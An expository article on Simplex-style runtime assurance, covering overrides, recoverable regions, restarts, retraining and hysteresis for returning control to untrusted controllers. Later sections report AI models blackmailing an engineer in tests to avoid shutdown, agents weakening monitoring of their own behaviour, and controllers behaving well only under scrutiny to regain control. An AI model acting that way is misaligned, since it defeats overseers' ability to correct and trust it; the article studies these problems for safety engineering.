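# Returning control to an untrusted controller after a safety override

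## The safety override and why control is ever given back

A safety override occurs when an automated system transfers control from the component that normally runs it to a simpler one that exists to prevent harm. Aircraft, cars, drones, medical pumps and factory machinery all use such overrides. They are part of a wider technique called runtime assurance, in which engineers check that a system is safe while it operates because they could not check everything beforehand. Usually this is because the normal controller is too complex to verify, or because it is a neural network whose behaviour came from training and not from a specification. There is a large literature on when to take control away from such a controller, but much less on when to give it back.

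*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from May 2016. A student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system returns control as soon as the flight path clears the terrain, even if the pilot is still unconscious, so it has to be ready to take over again.

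### The Simplex architecture

Most work on returning control starts from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. The system being controlled, such as a rover, a drone or a heated building, is called the plant. Two controllers compute commands for it. The complex controller (also called the advanced, performant or high-performance controller) performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The safety controller is simple enough to verify, and usually slower or clumsier. A decision module, also verified, chooses which controller acts on the plant at each moment.

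In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. The fast program runs first, with a guard that stops it from adding, deleting or altering items. The system then checks that the output is in order, which takes little time. If the output is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program instead. The combined system therefore sorts correctly no matter how bad the fast program is.

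Control is harder than sorting, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's decision module therefore checks only whether the command would leave the plant in a state that the safety controller could handle. If it might not, the module rejects the command. Otherwise, the module accepts it, even though it may be wrong. Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

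Simplex was originally meant to let factories upgrade software without stopping production, not to guard a neural network. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had brought the line down. The standard protection, running several identical copies and taking a majority vote, did not help. If only a minority of the copies are upgraded, the others outvote them, and if a majority are upgraded, a single bug takes down the system. Simplex allows the controllers to differ and evaluates them by their effect on the plant. In one demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software, inserting any bugs they liked, and the control never got worse. *The simplex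 architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a vapour-deposition process used in making semiconductors.

### The recoverable region and the override

Switching safely between controllers depends on knowing which states the safety controller can handle. Some states break no safety constraint yet but make a failure unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but is going to. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) separates admissible states, which satisfy every safety constraint at this instant, from recoverable states, from which the safety controller can keep satisfying them forever. The set of recoverable states is the recoverable region.

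Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state this exactly. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows when the plant is in state *s* and receives command *a*, and let *β*(*s*) be the safety controller's command in state *s*. The recoverable region *R* is the largest set with two properties:

- *R* contains no unsafe state.
- If *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) is in *R* too, so the safety controller never leaves the region once it starts inside.

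The override condition is that the decision module must switch whenever the complex controller proposes a command *a* for which *f*(*s*, *a*) lies outside *R*. It may also switch on other occasions out of caution.

For example, a rover is driving straight at an obstacle at 10 m/s. It can speed up or brake at 5 m/s², and its decision module acts every 0.1 s. The safety controller brakes as hard as it can. Braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), here 100/10 = 10 m, so at this speed the rover is in a recoverable state as long as the obstacle is at least 10 m away.

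The decision module cannot wait until the obstacle is 10 m away, because the complex controller will control the rover for a full step before the next check. If it accelerates fully during that step, the rover covers 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 5 × 0.1² = 1.025 m and reaches 10.5 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 10.5²/10 = 11.025 m, for a total of 12.05 m. If the obstacle is any closer than that, the module must override the controller now, because after one more step the rover might not be able to brake in time.

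The 12.05 m figure assumes the worst command the complex controller could give. Mehmood and colleagues base their override on a similar worst case. Phan and colleagues instead simulate the command the complex controller has proposed. This is more lenient, because a rover needs only 11 m if the proposed command is to hold its speed, and only 10 m if it is to brake. Their simulated rover is smaller and slower, with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and braking of 1.6 m/s². It needs 0.2 m to stop from top speed, and they add 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for blind spots between its 32 distance sensors. At top speed, it is therefore recoverable only when every sensor reads at least 0.41 m.

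The region depends on the safety controller as much as on the plant. If the first rover's brakes were half as strong, it would need 20 m to stop from 10 m/s, and the complex controller would lose control much earlier even though its own behaviour hadn't changed. Underestimating the region has the same effect. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main weakness of current Simplex designs. Engineers who cannot compute the region exactly have to underestimate it, and the decision module then switches before it needs to. Some overrides therefore result more from a conservative estimate than from anything the complex controller did.

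### What happened after the switch

According to Phan and colleagues, the designs in the original papers disabled the complex controller after an override, and the safety controller stayed in charge until a person re-enabled the complex one by hand.

In a factory upgrade, an override means that the new software has failed, so it makes sense to run the old version until the engineers nearby have fixed the new one. This arrangement suits a drone or a car badly, because the complex controller will remain unverified for its whole working life and overrides become a routine part of operation. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) tested two drone controllers, one from the open-source autopilot PX4 and one built from data. Both flew acceptably for most of the mission but dangerously in a few manoeuvres. Banning such a controller after its first bad manoeuvre would also prevent the good flying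 it does the rest of the time.

How much harm a permanent override does depends on the safety controller. The rover that only brakes will stop short of the obstacle and stay there until its battery runs out. The safety controller in Phan and colleagues' rover is a little better. It stops, picks a safe heading at random and drives on, but it doesn't try to reach the target. The override occurred in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs, and if control had never been returned, the rover would have reached its target in those runs only by luck. The same paper also describes an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. An overdose cannot be undone, so all the safety controller can do is turn the pump off. That is the right response to the threat of low blood sugar, but leaving the pump off permanently would deprive the patient of insulin.

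*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) makes the general complaint that a safety controller that stays in charge after the threat has passed can delay the mission or ignore it. Researchers have measured this effect on the mission less carefully than collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work on runtime filters concentrated on matters such as collisions and staying on the drivable road, and much less on whether the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget.

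Later designs therefore added a way to return control. Desai and colleagues defined a smaller, "safer" region inside the safe one, and the decision module hands control back only after the safety controller has brought the drone into that smaller region. They presented this as something existing frameworks lacked, and *SOTER on ROS* (2020) describes Phan and colleagues' return mechanism as a subsequent alternative to it. As late as 2023, Luo and colleagues wrote that the decision logic usually switches one way only, with some exceptions. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), switching back is one of the decision module's two actions, which it takes when the system is "safe and stable".

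Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched designs, which return control as soon as the override condition stops holding, from latched designs, which wait for a separate return condition. That condition might be a fixed time under the safety controller, a particular configuration of the plant, or a human operator's judgement after investigating the problem.

Phan and colleagues argue that returning control at a bad time is not dangerous, provided that control never returns in a state where the override condition already holds. The decision module goes on checking every command after the return, so a controller that gets control back too early will lose it again. This wastes effort and may cause chattering, the rapid switching back and forth that can wear out actuators. Luo and colleagues add that the return, unlike the override, is not urgent, since the plant is safe while the decision module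 decides. These arguments depend on the decision module working, on the recoverable region being right, and on a particular idea of what is wrong with the complex controller.

### Three meanings of "untrusted"

An *unverified* controller is one whose commands nobody has shown to meet the specification. Any errors it makes have ordinary causes, such as a bug or a situation missing from its training data. Simplex does not rely on the controller being correct, so the architecture transfers readily to new kinds of controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime safety layer for vehicles and drones that incorporate foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current AI systems.

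A *compromised* controller is under an intruder's influence, and verification does not protect against that. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) cites Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers. In one instance it drove motors that normally run between 807 and 1,210 Hz up to 1,410 Hz and then down to 2 Hz, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Such an attack threatens the assumption Sha calls protection, that nothing in the complex part of the system can corrupt the simple part. Early Simplex designs ran all three components as ordinary application software, so an intruder who controlled the operating system could also reach the safety controller and the decision module. The safety guarantee holds only if those two components execute correctly in every control cycle (*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, 2017).

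Mohan and colleagues therefore place them on separate, trusted hardware, which also monitors how long the control program takes to run, since injected code changes the timing. The 1995 report by Sha and colleagues had already described a version with three computers that withstands malicious action confined to one of them. Even when the trusted hardware stays secure, an intruder complicates the decision to return control, because a plant being back in a safe state is no evidence that the intruder has left.

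A *strategic* controller, which need not be faulty or hacked, chooses its behaviour based on how it will be judged and whether it will keep or regain control. Its conduct under scrutiny therefore may not be a fair sample of its conduct afterwards. If the recoverable region is right and the decision module is intact, the override still stops the rover short of the obstacle, whatever the complex controller is aiming at. But a run of good proposals is weaker evidence for giving control back, because such a controller might make them in order to regain control.

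### Decisions after an override

Suppose the rover has braked and stopped a few metres from the obstacle. Its designer has to settle several questions, which have a fairly natural order.

1. What caused the override, and does the complex controller need a restart or retraining before it drives again?
2. How far from danger must the rover be, and how long must it wait, before control returns?
3. Given how the complex controller is likely to drive from here, will the decision module soon have to take control away again?
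4. Once the complex controller has control, how long may it hold it?
5. If the controller may be strategic, how much does its good behaviour in the meantime count for, and what do experiments on AI models suggest about that?
6. When the controller is an AI agent and the override has cut it off from tools, data or networks, which permissions should it get back, and on whose decision?

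## Finding the cause, then restarting or retraining the controller

An override stops the rover when the next command might take it out of its recoverable region, but it doesn't identify the cause. The right remedy depends on the cause, and the wrong one can do harm. For example, retraining a neural network to cope with a bent wheel would make the rover drive worse once someone replaces the wheel.

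| Cause | Example | How it shows | Before control returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing disturbance | A short, steep slope | The rover briefly stops moving as its model predicts | Wait for it to pass |
| Lasting hardware fault | A bent wheel | The mismatch with the model persists | Repair the part, or recalculate the recoverable region |
| Software bug | A frozen program, or a wrong sign in the steering code | The rover moves as commanded, but the commands are wrong, late or missing | Restart if the fault arose in memory, correct the code if it is in the program |
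| Intrusion | Someone has replaced the steering program | The program takes an unusual time to run, or nothing shows | Reload a clean copy and close the way in |
| Learned disposition | The network cuts corners too closely | The same bad command recurs in the same situation, even after a restart | Retrain, then test in new situations |

Sometimes none of these applies, because the override came from an overcautious estimate of the recoverable region. Then only the estimate needs repair.

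Causes can also be hard to tell apart. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of failures in computer-controlled physical systems, sorts faults by origin into unintentional ones, attacks, and mismatches between the software's model and the real plant. For example, a drone that takes on a heavy load can become unstable because its firmware still uses the settings for a light one, even though no part has broken and nobody has attacked it. Attackers can also make a disturbance resemble expected noise, which makes it hard for a purely statistical detector to recognise.

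### Damage to the plant or a fault in the software

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, separate physical failures from software failures by comparing the plant's motion with the commands it received. They describe the plant by the equation

*ẋ* = *Ax* + *Bu* + *f*

where *x* is the state, *ẋ* its rate of change and *u* the command. The known matrices *A* and *B* describe the undamaged plant, and *f* is everything that this description leaves out. Normally *f* is small, and a physical failure makes it larger. A verified component called the uncertainty monitor uses the measured state and the command to estimate *f*, after a filter has smoothed out rapid changes.

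Suppose the rover brakes at 5 m/s² on a slope that pulls it forward at 2 m/s². It slows at only 3 m/s², and the monitor attributes the missing 2 m/s² to *f*. Now suppose the ground is level and a bug makes the controller command an acceleration of 5 m/s² towards the obstacle. The rover does exactly what the model predicts for that command, so *f* is zero. Bad commands therefore don't change the estimate of *f*.

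RSimplex overrides the complex controller when the estimate of *f* exceeds what an undamaged plant could produce, or when the state is about to leave the safety envelope, a conservative version of the recoverable region. If the state reaches the edge of the envelope while the estimate of *f* is still low, the likely cause is software.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft. They injected a physical failure in 5,000 runs with different starting states and failure times, and the monitor detected it within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of them. When they made the complex controller issue random commands instead, the aircraft became unstable but the estimate correctly stayed below its threshold. Software faults took longer to show. In one run, a fault that began at 0.25 seconds caused an override only at 0.56 seconds, when the aircraft reached the edge of the envelope.

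The smoothing can also hide fast physical disturbances. The monitor missed one that oscillated 150 times a second because the filter removed most of it. The envelope would still have triggered an override in time to keep the aircraft safe, but anyone using the low estimate to find the cause would have blamed the software. The method assumes that sensors and actuators work, so a faulty sensor could make a healthy plant look damaged.

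RSimplex has no step for returning control, but its monitor could help with that decision. On the slope, the monitor's estimate of the mismatch falls back to zero once the rover reaches level ground, and nothing needs repair. With a bent wheel, the estimate stays high, and the old recoverable region may no longer be right. The effect can be large even on the slope, where a rover that slows at 3 m/s² needs 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s instead of 10 m. If the mismatch is permanent, the engineers have to recalculate the region before they can rely on it to decide when to return control.

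### Intruders and execution time

An intruder's commands can look like the result of a bug, and an intruder might wait until the complex controller is back in charge before doing anything unusual. Mohan and colleagues' trusted hardware therefore also measures how long the control program takes to run.

Timing can reveal an intrusion because control programs are usually simple and repetitive. In the Secure System Simplex Architecture, one pass of a program balancing an inverted pendulum took 4.8 to 5.4 µs (millionths of a second). The program sends the trusted hardware a message when it starts and finishes each pass. The hardware switches to the safety controller if a pass takes less than 4.6 µs or more than 5.7 µs, a range that allows for small delays in the connection. It also times the idle periods between passes, so that an intruder cannot run code unnoticed during them.

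This arrangement catches changes in running time as small as about 0.6 µs and detects a violation within 5.7 µs. For comparison, when Mohan and colleagues took control of the pendulum and tried to knock it over as quickly as possible, a decision module that watched only the pendulum's motion took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to detect the attack.

The test was an easy one, because the "malicious code" was a loop of extra arithmetic that the researchers had inserted themselves. A real intruder might reproduce the normal timing, or change a stored number without adding any instructions, so normal timing is not enough to show that an intruder has gone. Timing would also be a poor way to find tampered weights or bad behavior learned in training, because a neural network of fixed size usually does the same amount of arithmetic whatever its weights are. False alarms are possible too,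 because traffic on the computer's internal connections occasionally made a pass much slower.

### Restarting from a clean copy

Reloading the software from a trusted copy can remove an undetected intruder. The technique was first used on programs that become unreliable after running for a long time, according to *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets* (2018). *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* (2018) applies it to attacks that the system cannot detect, by reloading the software periodically whether or not anything seems wrong.

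Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, describe a full restart. It goes as follows:

1. A timer on an isolated piece of hardware triggers the restart. The main software cannot cancel it.
2. While the computer reboots, the actuators go on carrying out the last command they received.
3. The computer loads the operating system and control programs from read-only memory. Its network and debugging connections stay off, and only the sensors and actuators remain connected.
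4. The safety controller runs the plant during this isolated period. If the plant is too close to danger, the period continues until the safety controller has moved it further away.
5. The computer sets the timer for the next restart, which the hardware allows only once per cycle. It then reconnects the network and starts the complex controller.

The next restart is scheduled before the network is reconnected, so its time is already fixed when an intruder could first get in. How far ahead to set the restart depends on how long the complex controller can safely hold control.

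Restarting works only if the stored copy is clean. Abdi and colleagues assume that it contains no malicious code and that nobody can alter it while the system is running. If an intruder had tampered with the copy before the engineers stored it, each restart would reinstall the altered code.

Some designs save a copy during operation instead. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Optimal Control and Software Rejuvenation* (2023), a drone starts in a secure mode and saves an image of its running software just before it switches to the main controller. The image includes the drone's current target position, so the drone can resume from there after a restart. But the design assumes that the software is clean when the image is saved. If an attacker has already compromised it, a restart will restore the compromised software.

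A clean copy may also contain the weakness that let the intruder in. Abdi and colleagues allow for this and warn that restarting alone may even make it easier to break in again. For systems that restart on a fixed schedule, they give the probability of damage over *k* periods between restarts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the probability that an attacker damages the plant in one period. If *p* is 5%, the probability of damage reaches 64% after 20 periods.

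Restarting still helps against attacks that need longer than the time between restarts, since the attacker has to begin again each time. But it can make damage more likely if the danger is greatest soon after startup. In one example, an attack was likely to succeed either early on or much later. Restarting every 20 time units kept returning the system to the early dangerous period, and for much of the run damage was more likely than without restarts. So before the complex controller regains control after an intrusion, someone should also find and close the way in, or keep the controller off the network.

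### Faults that survive a restart

Restarts also fix some ordinary software faults. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system with a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless the software keeps resetting it. In every control cycle, a small verified program resets the watchdog only if the decision module and safety controller have produced fresh results. Otherwise, the timer runs out and the computer reloads all its software in less than 250 milliseconds.

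Restarting fixes faults that arise while the software is running, such as a frozen operating system. It doesn't fix a mistake in the program itself, because the stored copy contains the same mistake. Jagtap and colleagues rely on the decision module, rather than restarts, to handle bad commands from the complex controller, which in their design may be a neural network.

The behaviour of a neural network depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A restart restores the same weights, so the network gives the same command in the same state. If it drove the rover at the obstacle because of what it had learned, it will do so again from the same approach. A restart would help only if something had altered the weights in the computer's memory.

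After a restart, engineers can check whether the fault remains by feeding the network the sensor readings from just before the override, while the safety controller stays in charge. If the network proposes the same bad command, the fault is probably in the stored program or weights, and another restart won't remove it. (A network that chooses partly at random would need several trials.) If the program is correct, the weights have to change.

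### Retraining in shadow mode

The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues retrains the network while the safety controller is driving. The network runs in shadow mode: it goes on proposing commands, but the plant does not carry them out. At each time step, an adaptation module simulates what the proposed command *a* would have done in state *s*, records the resulting state *s*′, and gives the command a reward:

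- *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *r*<sub>unrecov</sub>, a large negative number, if the command meets the override condition.
- *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *r*<sub>perf</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), a measure of performance, otherwise.

For the rover, a command that meets the override condition scores −20,000 and one that reaches the target scores 10,000. Any other command scores −1 − 20*d*, where *d* is the distance to the target in metres. A step that ends 3 m from the target scores −61, so more than 300 such steps would be needed to match the penalty for one override. The network learns to reach the target quickly, but to take longer if that avoids an override.

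Each record goes into a pool of up to a million samples, and the training algorithm draws on this pool to adjust the weights. Phan and colleagues start with the pool left over from the network's original training and let new samples gradually replace the old ones. They found that this made learning more stable and allowed retraining to begin at once. Adding random variation to the proposed commands also helped, as did collecting samples both in shadow mode and while the network was in charge. The weights change only while the safety controller is in charge.

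The safety controller's commands never enter the pool. Although these commands are safe, Phan and colleagues expected that training the network to imitate them would make it perform worse, and a test on an inverted pendulum pointed to a more serious problem. They trained networks from scratch with two learning algorithms, each in two ways. In one version, whenever the network proposed an unrecoverable command, they substituted the safety controller's command and trained on that. In the other, they kept the bad command as a sample and penalised it. They then ran each network from the same 1,000 random starting states, without substituting any commands.

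The networks trained on substitutes produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. The penalised networks never did, and completed all 500 steps in every run. Substituting random safe commands for the safety controller's also failed in every run. This may be because a network trained only on safe commands isn't penalised for its mistakes while the filter is on, so it never learns what is wrong with unsafe commands.

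Retraining after overrides also worked, though more slowly. Phan and colleagues took the rover's network at several stages and ran it alone from 1,000 starting states:

| Retraining updates | Runs that met the override condition | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| about 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

These updates helped more than 3 million additional samples of the original training, probably because they concentrated on situations the rover had met. The artificial pancreas's network, which Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained, improved faster. Overrides occurred in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

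Phan and colleagues conclude that the decision module can return control with high confidence that the network will not repeat its mistakes. The rover's results do not support this for a single override. The 71,000 updates came from 456 runs, or about 156 updates per run. The first 20,000 updates represent well over a hundred runs with an override, and they reduced the number of failures by only about a fifth. The rover's return condition depends only on the distance to obstacles, so it doesn't test whether retraining has worked. If the network repeated a mistake, this would lead to another override rather than a collision.

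The method also depends on a correct diagnosis. The samples come from a simulation based on a model of the plant, so if the real cause was a bent wheel that the model doesn't include, the network will train on dynamics that no longer match the rover's. If the engineers underestimated the recoverable region, the penalty will train the network to avoid safe manoeuvres.

Retraining also complicates restarts. A restart brings back the old weights unless someone has stored the new ones, and if the system can update the stored copy, that copy is no longer read-only. Someone would have to check the new weights before they become the trusted copy.

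### Whether the repair holds in new situations

The rover's obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing, so the results are weak evidence of how well the repair would work elsewhere. This is a bigger problem for AI models that write text and operate software, because they face a much wider range of situations and usually nobody can define a recoverable region for them.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a repair at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In earlier tests with fictional scenarios, models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first considered three possible causes: training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, other skills might have carried over badly, or the safety training might have left a gap. They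 concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, while the tests had it act on its own with software tools.

The researchers generated about 10,000 training examples resembling the test, in which the model had a chance to misbehave and didn't take it. Training on these reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

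But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of repair risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. If a controller has been trained on the situation that caused its override, passing a test on that situation is weak evidence that it should get control back. Such training might even teach a model to behave well only when it seems to be watched.

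Some less direct training worked better. In one set of examples, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These examples resembled the test much less, but they reduced misbehaviour about as much with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour on the test rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles. Training on documents about those principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, and the benefit lasted through later training. The researchers still could not rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests didn't cover.

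Like the better methods of Kutasov and colleagues, repairs reported by Anthropic carried over to new tests. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to correct ten kinds of failure in other models, including deception and flattery, by repeatedly proposing a training method, trying it and measuring the result. The best methods worked on tests that Claude had not seen during the search, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This suggests that the final tests of a repair should be ones that played no part in designing it. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

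Companies already have to make such decisions about models in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The new tests should catch those failures if they recur. Because the same failures also guided the repair, the tests are weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

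Sometimes the search for a cause fails. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which AI agents had weakened the monitoring of their own behaviour, and said it had no satisfying explanation. A company in that position can retrain the agents on the incidents and check that they no longer repeat the behaviour in the same circumstances, but without knowing the cause, it cannot tell which other circumstances to test.

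## Setting a safety margin and a waiting time

Once engineers have repaired the complex controller, or found that it needed no repair, the decision module must choose when to return control. The simplest rule is to return it as soon as the override condition stops holding, as in the unlatched designs that Hobbs and colleagues describe. On the rover, the complex controller can keep control for only a tenth of a second under this rule.

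Suppose the safety controller has slowed the rover to 5 m/s and the obstacle is 4 m away. If the complex controller accelerated fully for one step, the rover would cover 0.525 m and reach 5.5 m/s, and it would then need 3.025 m to stop. The total of 3.55 m is less than 4 m, so the rover passes the test, and the complex controller gets control back and accelerates. One step later the obstacle is 3.475 m away, but the test now requires 4.175 m, so the decision module has to override the complex controller again.

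The spare distance is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance the rover needs to stop. Full braking doesn't change it, because both distances shrink by the same amount. One step of full acceleration from speed *v* reduces it by 0.2*v* + 0.05 m. The rover had 1.5 m to spare before the return and has 0.45 m after it. Another 0.7 s of braking slows the rover to 2 m/s. One step of acceleration from that speed uses exactly 0.45 m, so the rover passes the test again. If the complex controller accelerates again, the next override will stop the rover just as it touches the obstacle.

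This chattering can happen even if the complex controller does nothing wrong. Jäger and colleagues point out that in safety filters, which correct unsafe commands instead of switching controllers, small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly turn a constraint on and off.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means requiring more than the end of the override condition before returning control. The plant must also move some distance into the safe region or stay safe for some time.

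### Distance from the boundary

The most direct form of hysteresis is a margin large enough for several steps of bad driving. If the first rover accelerates fully for *m* steps, it uses up 0.2*vm* + 0.05*m*² m of spare distance. Requiring at least that much before the return guarantees the complex controller *m* steps of control, whatever it does. For the rover that was braking at 5 m/s with the obstacle 4 m away, the choice of *m* has these effects:

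| Steps guaranteed (*m*) | Distance needed at 5 m/s | When control returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.55 m | At once |
| 2 | 4.70 m | After 0.4 s, at 3 m/s |
| 3 | 5.95 m | After 0.7 s, at 1.5 m/s |
| 5 | 8.75 m | After 1 s, at a standstill |
| 6 | 10.30 m | Never, unless the rover turns or backs away |

Increasing the margin therefore first delays the return of control and, beyond a certain size, prevents it. Whether this matters depends on the safety controller, because one that can turn away from the obstacle will eventually satisfy a strict condition, while one that only brakes may never do so.

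Phan and colleagues give a general version of this rule. Control returns in state *s* if

inf *d*(*s*, *s*′) > *ε*

where *d* measures the distance between two states, *s*′ ranges over all states in which the network's command would trigger an override, and *ε* is the margin. The infimum picks out the nearest such state. The paper prints a supremum instead, which would pick out the farthest. Under that version, a rover about to hit a wall could get control back because there was another wall a long way off.

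This seems to be a misprint, since the rule they used for their own rover depends on the nearest obstacle. It requires every distance sensor to read at least *m* × *v*<sub>max</sub> × Δ*t* + 0.41 m, where *v*<sub>max</sub> is the top speed, Δ*t* is the time step and 0.41 m is the distance the rover needs at top speed. With *m* = 5, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and steps of 0.1 s, the threshold is 0.81 m. Meeting this threshold rules out another override for the next four steps.

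The rule is simple but strict because it assumes top speed even when the rover is standing still. For example, a rover 0.2 m wide has 0.65 m on each side in the middle of a 1.5 m corridor. The network may drive down this corridor at full speed, but if it loses control there, it can't regain control until the safety controller, choosing headings at random, has found a way out. In runs with an override, the safety controller was in charge for about 156 steps on average, whereas runs with the original network alone lasted about 139 steps in total.

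Phan and colleagues report that the system's behaviour was not very sensitive to the exact value of *ε*. That is plausible when obstacles are far apart, because a rover that has moved away from one obstacle will soon satisfy any moderate margin. The value would matter more in a crowded space.

### A smaller region inside the safe one

A distance margin is the same in every direction, but some states are much easier to recover from than others. Desai and colleagues account for this with a "safer" region, which contains only states from which the drone remains safe for a short time even under the worst commands. Making this inner region larger lets the complex controller fly more of the mission, but it also allows more switching.

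Jäger and colleagues construct such a region for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. They describe the robot's state *x* by two numbers, its sideways distance from the path and its heading error, and combine them into one measure:

*V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*

The matrix *P* sets how much each error counts. States with *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* form an ellipse around the path, and inside it the safety controller always reduces *V*. The decision module returns control to the untrusted controller when *V*(*x*) ≤ *αc*, where *α* is a number below 1 that shrinks the ellipse.

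The choice of *α* made little difference in a detailed simulation with wheel slip and noisy sensors. When the researchers set it to 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 (no extra shrinking), the average deviation under the safety controller changed by at most 0.07 m. They explain that the region in which the override occurs is much larger than the ellipse, so the two boundaries are far apart even without extra shrinking. However, they compared how far the robot strayed, not how often it switched controllers, and *α* is meant to limit switching. They leave open whether this extra hysteresis is needed.

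They also argue that no waiting time is needed, because *V* guarantees stability under arbitrary switching once the robot is inside the ellipse. The theorem behind this claim applies only if every controller involved reduces *V*. Nobody has shown this for the complex controller, so once it regains control, the robot's safety depends on the next override.

On the real robot, the return condition sometimes took a long time to satisfy. The researchers injected steering faults while the robot drove in circles. With their most cautious override setting, the faster of two safety controllers took 2 s on average to reach the ellipse on the gentlest curve, but 12.7 s on the sharpest. At a less cautious setting, the gentlest curve produced 25 to 28 overrides per configuration, although the researchers had injected only 5 to 10 faults. Some of the extra overrides may have been false alarms. But returning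 control while a fault was still active would also cause extra overrides, and this could happen because being close to the path doesn't show that the steering works.

In a more realistic test, a neural network trained to imitate human driving controlled the robot on an urban track. Excluding the start and end of the track, the three runs had about one override each, and no override lasted longer than 1.05 s.

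### Conditions from barrier functions

Many plants have no obvious distance to measure. Engineers can instead use a barrier function *h*, which gives each state a number that is positive in recoverable states and falls to zero at the boundary. The rover's spare distance can serve as *h*. For a power network, *h* might be a long polynomial in voltages and currents.

Mehmood and colleagues base both switches on *λ*, the most that *h* could fall in one step under any command. The decision module overrides the complex controller when *h* < *λ* and returns control when *h* > *mλ*, with *m* greater than 1. They say this prevents another override for at least *m* steps, but this is guaranteed only if *λ* stays constant. The rover loses more spare distance per step as it speeds up, so a margin of five times the current loss would not cover five steps of acceleration. The module would then override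 the controller early, but the rover would not crash.

In a simulation of 15 robots moving as a flock, the robots spent only 2.47% of their time under the safety controller with this rule. The flock settled in about 18 s, compared with 40 s without any overrides, but this was a single pair of runs from one starting arrangement. In a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, the same design kept the voltage within its limits, but switching in either direction caused sudden jumps.

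Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, found the worst case too conservative, because it might keep the safety controller in charge for longer than they wanted. They use the current rate of change, *ḣ*, and return control when

*h*(*x*) ≥ *mη*|*ḣ*(*x*)|

where *η* is the length of a control step. The state must also be at least *m* steps away from every operating limit, such as the maximum voltage. If *h* kept changing at its current rate, it would take at least *m* steps to reach zero.

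To test this, they searched 100,000 starting states for ones in which small changes to the neural controller's input led to an unsafe command. They found between five and eight for each of three microgrid layouts. The override kept the voltage safe in all of them, and the wait before the return grew with *m*:

| *m* | Average steps under the safety controller, by layout |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7, 7 and 8 |
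| 3 | 11, 13 and 14 |
| 4 | 16, 17 and 19 |

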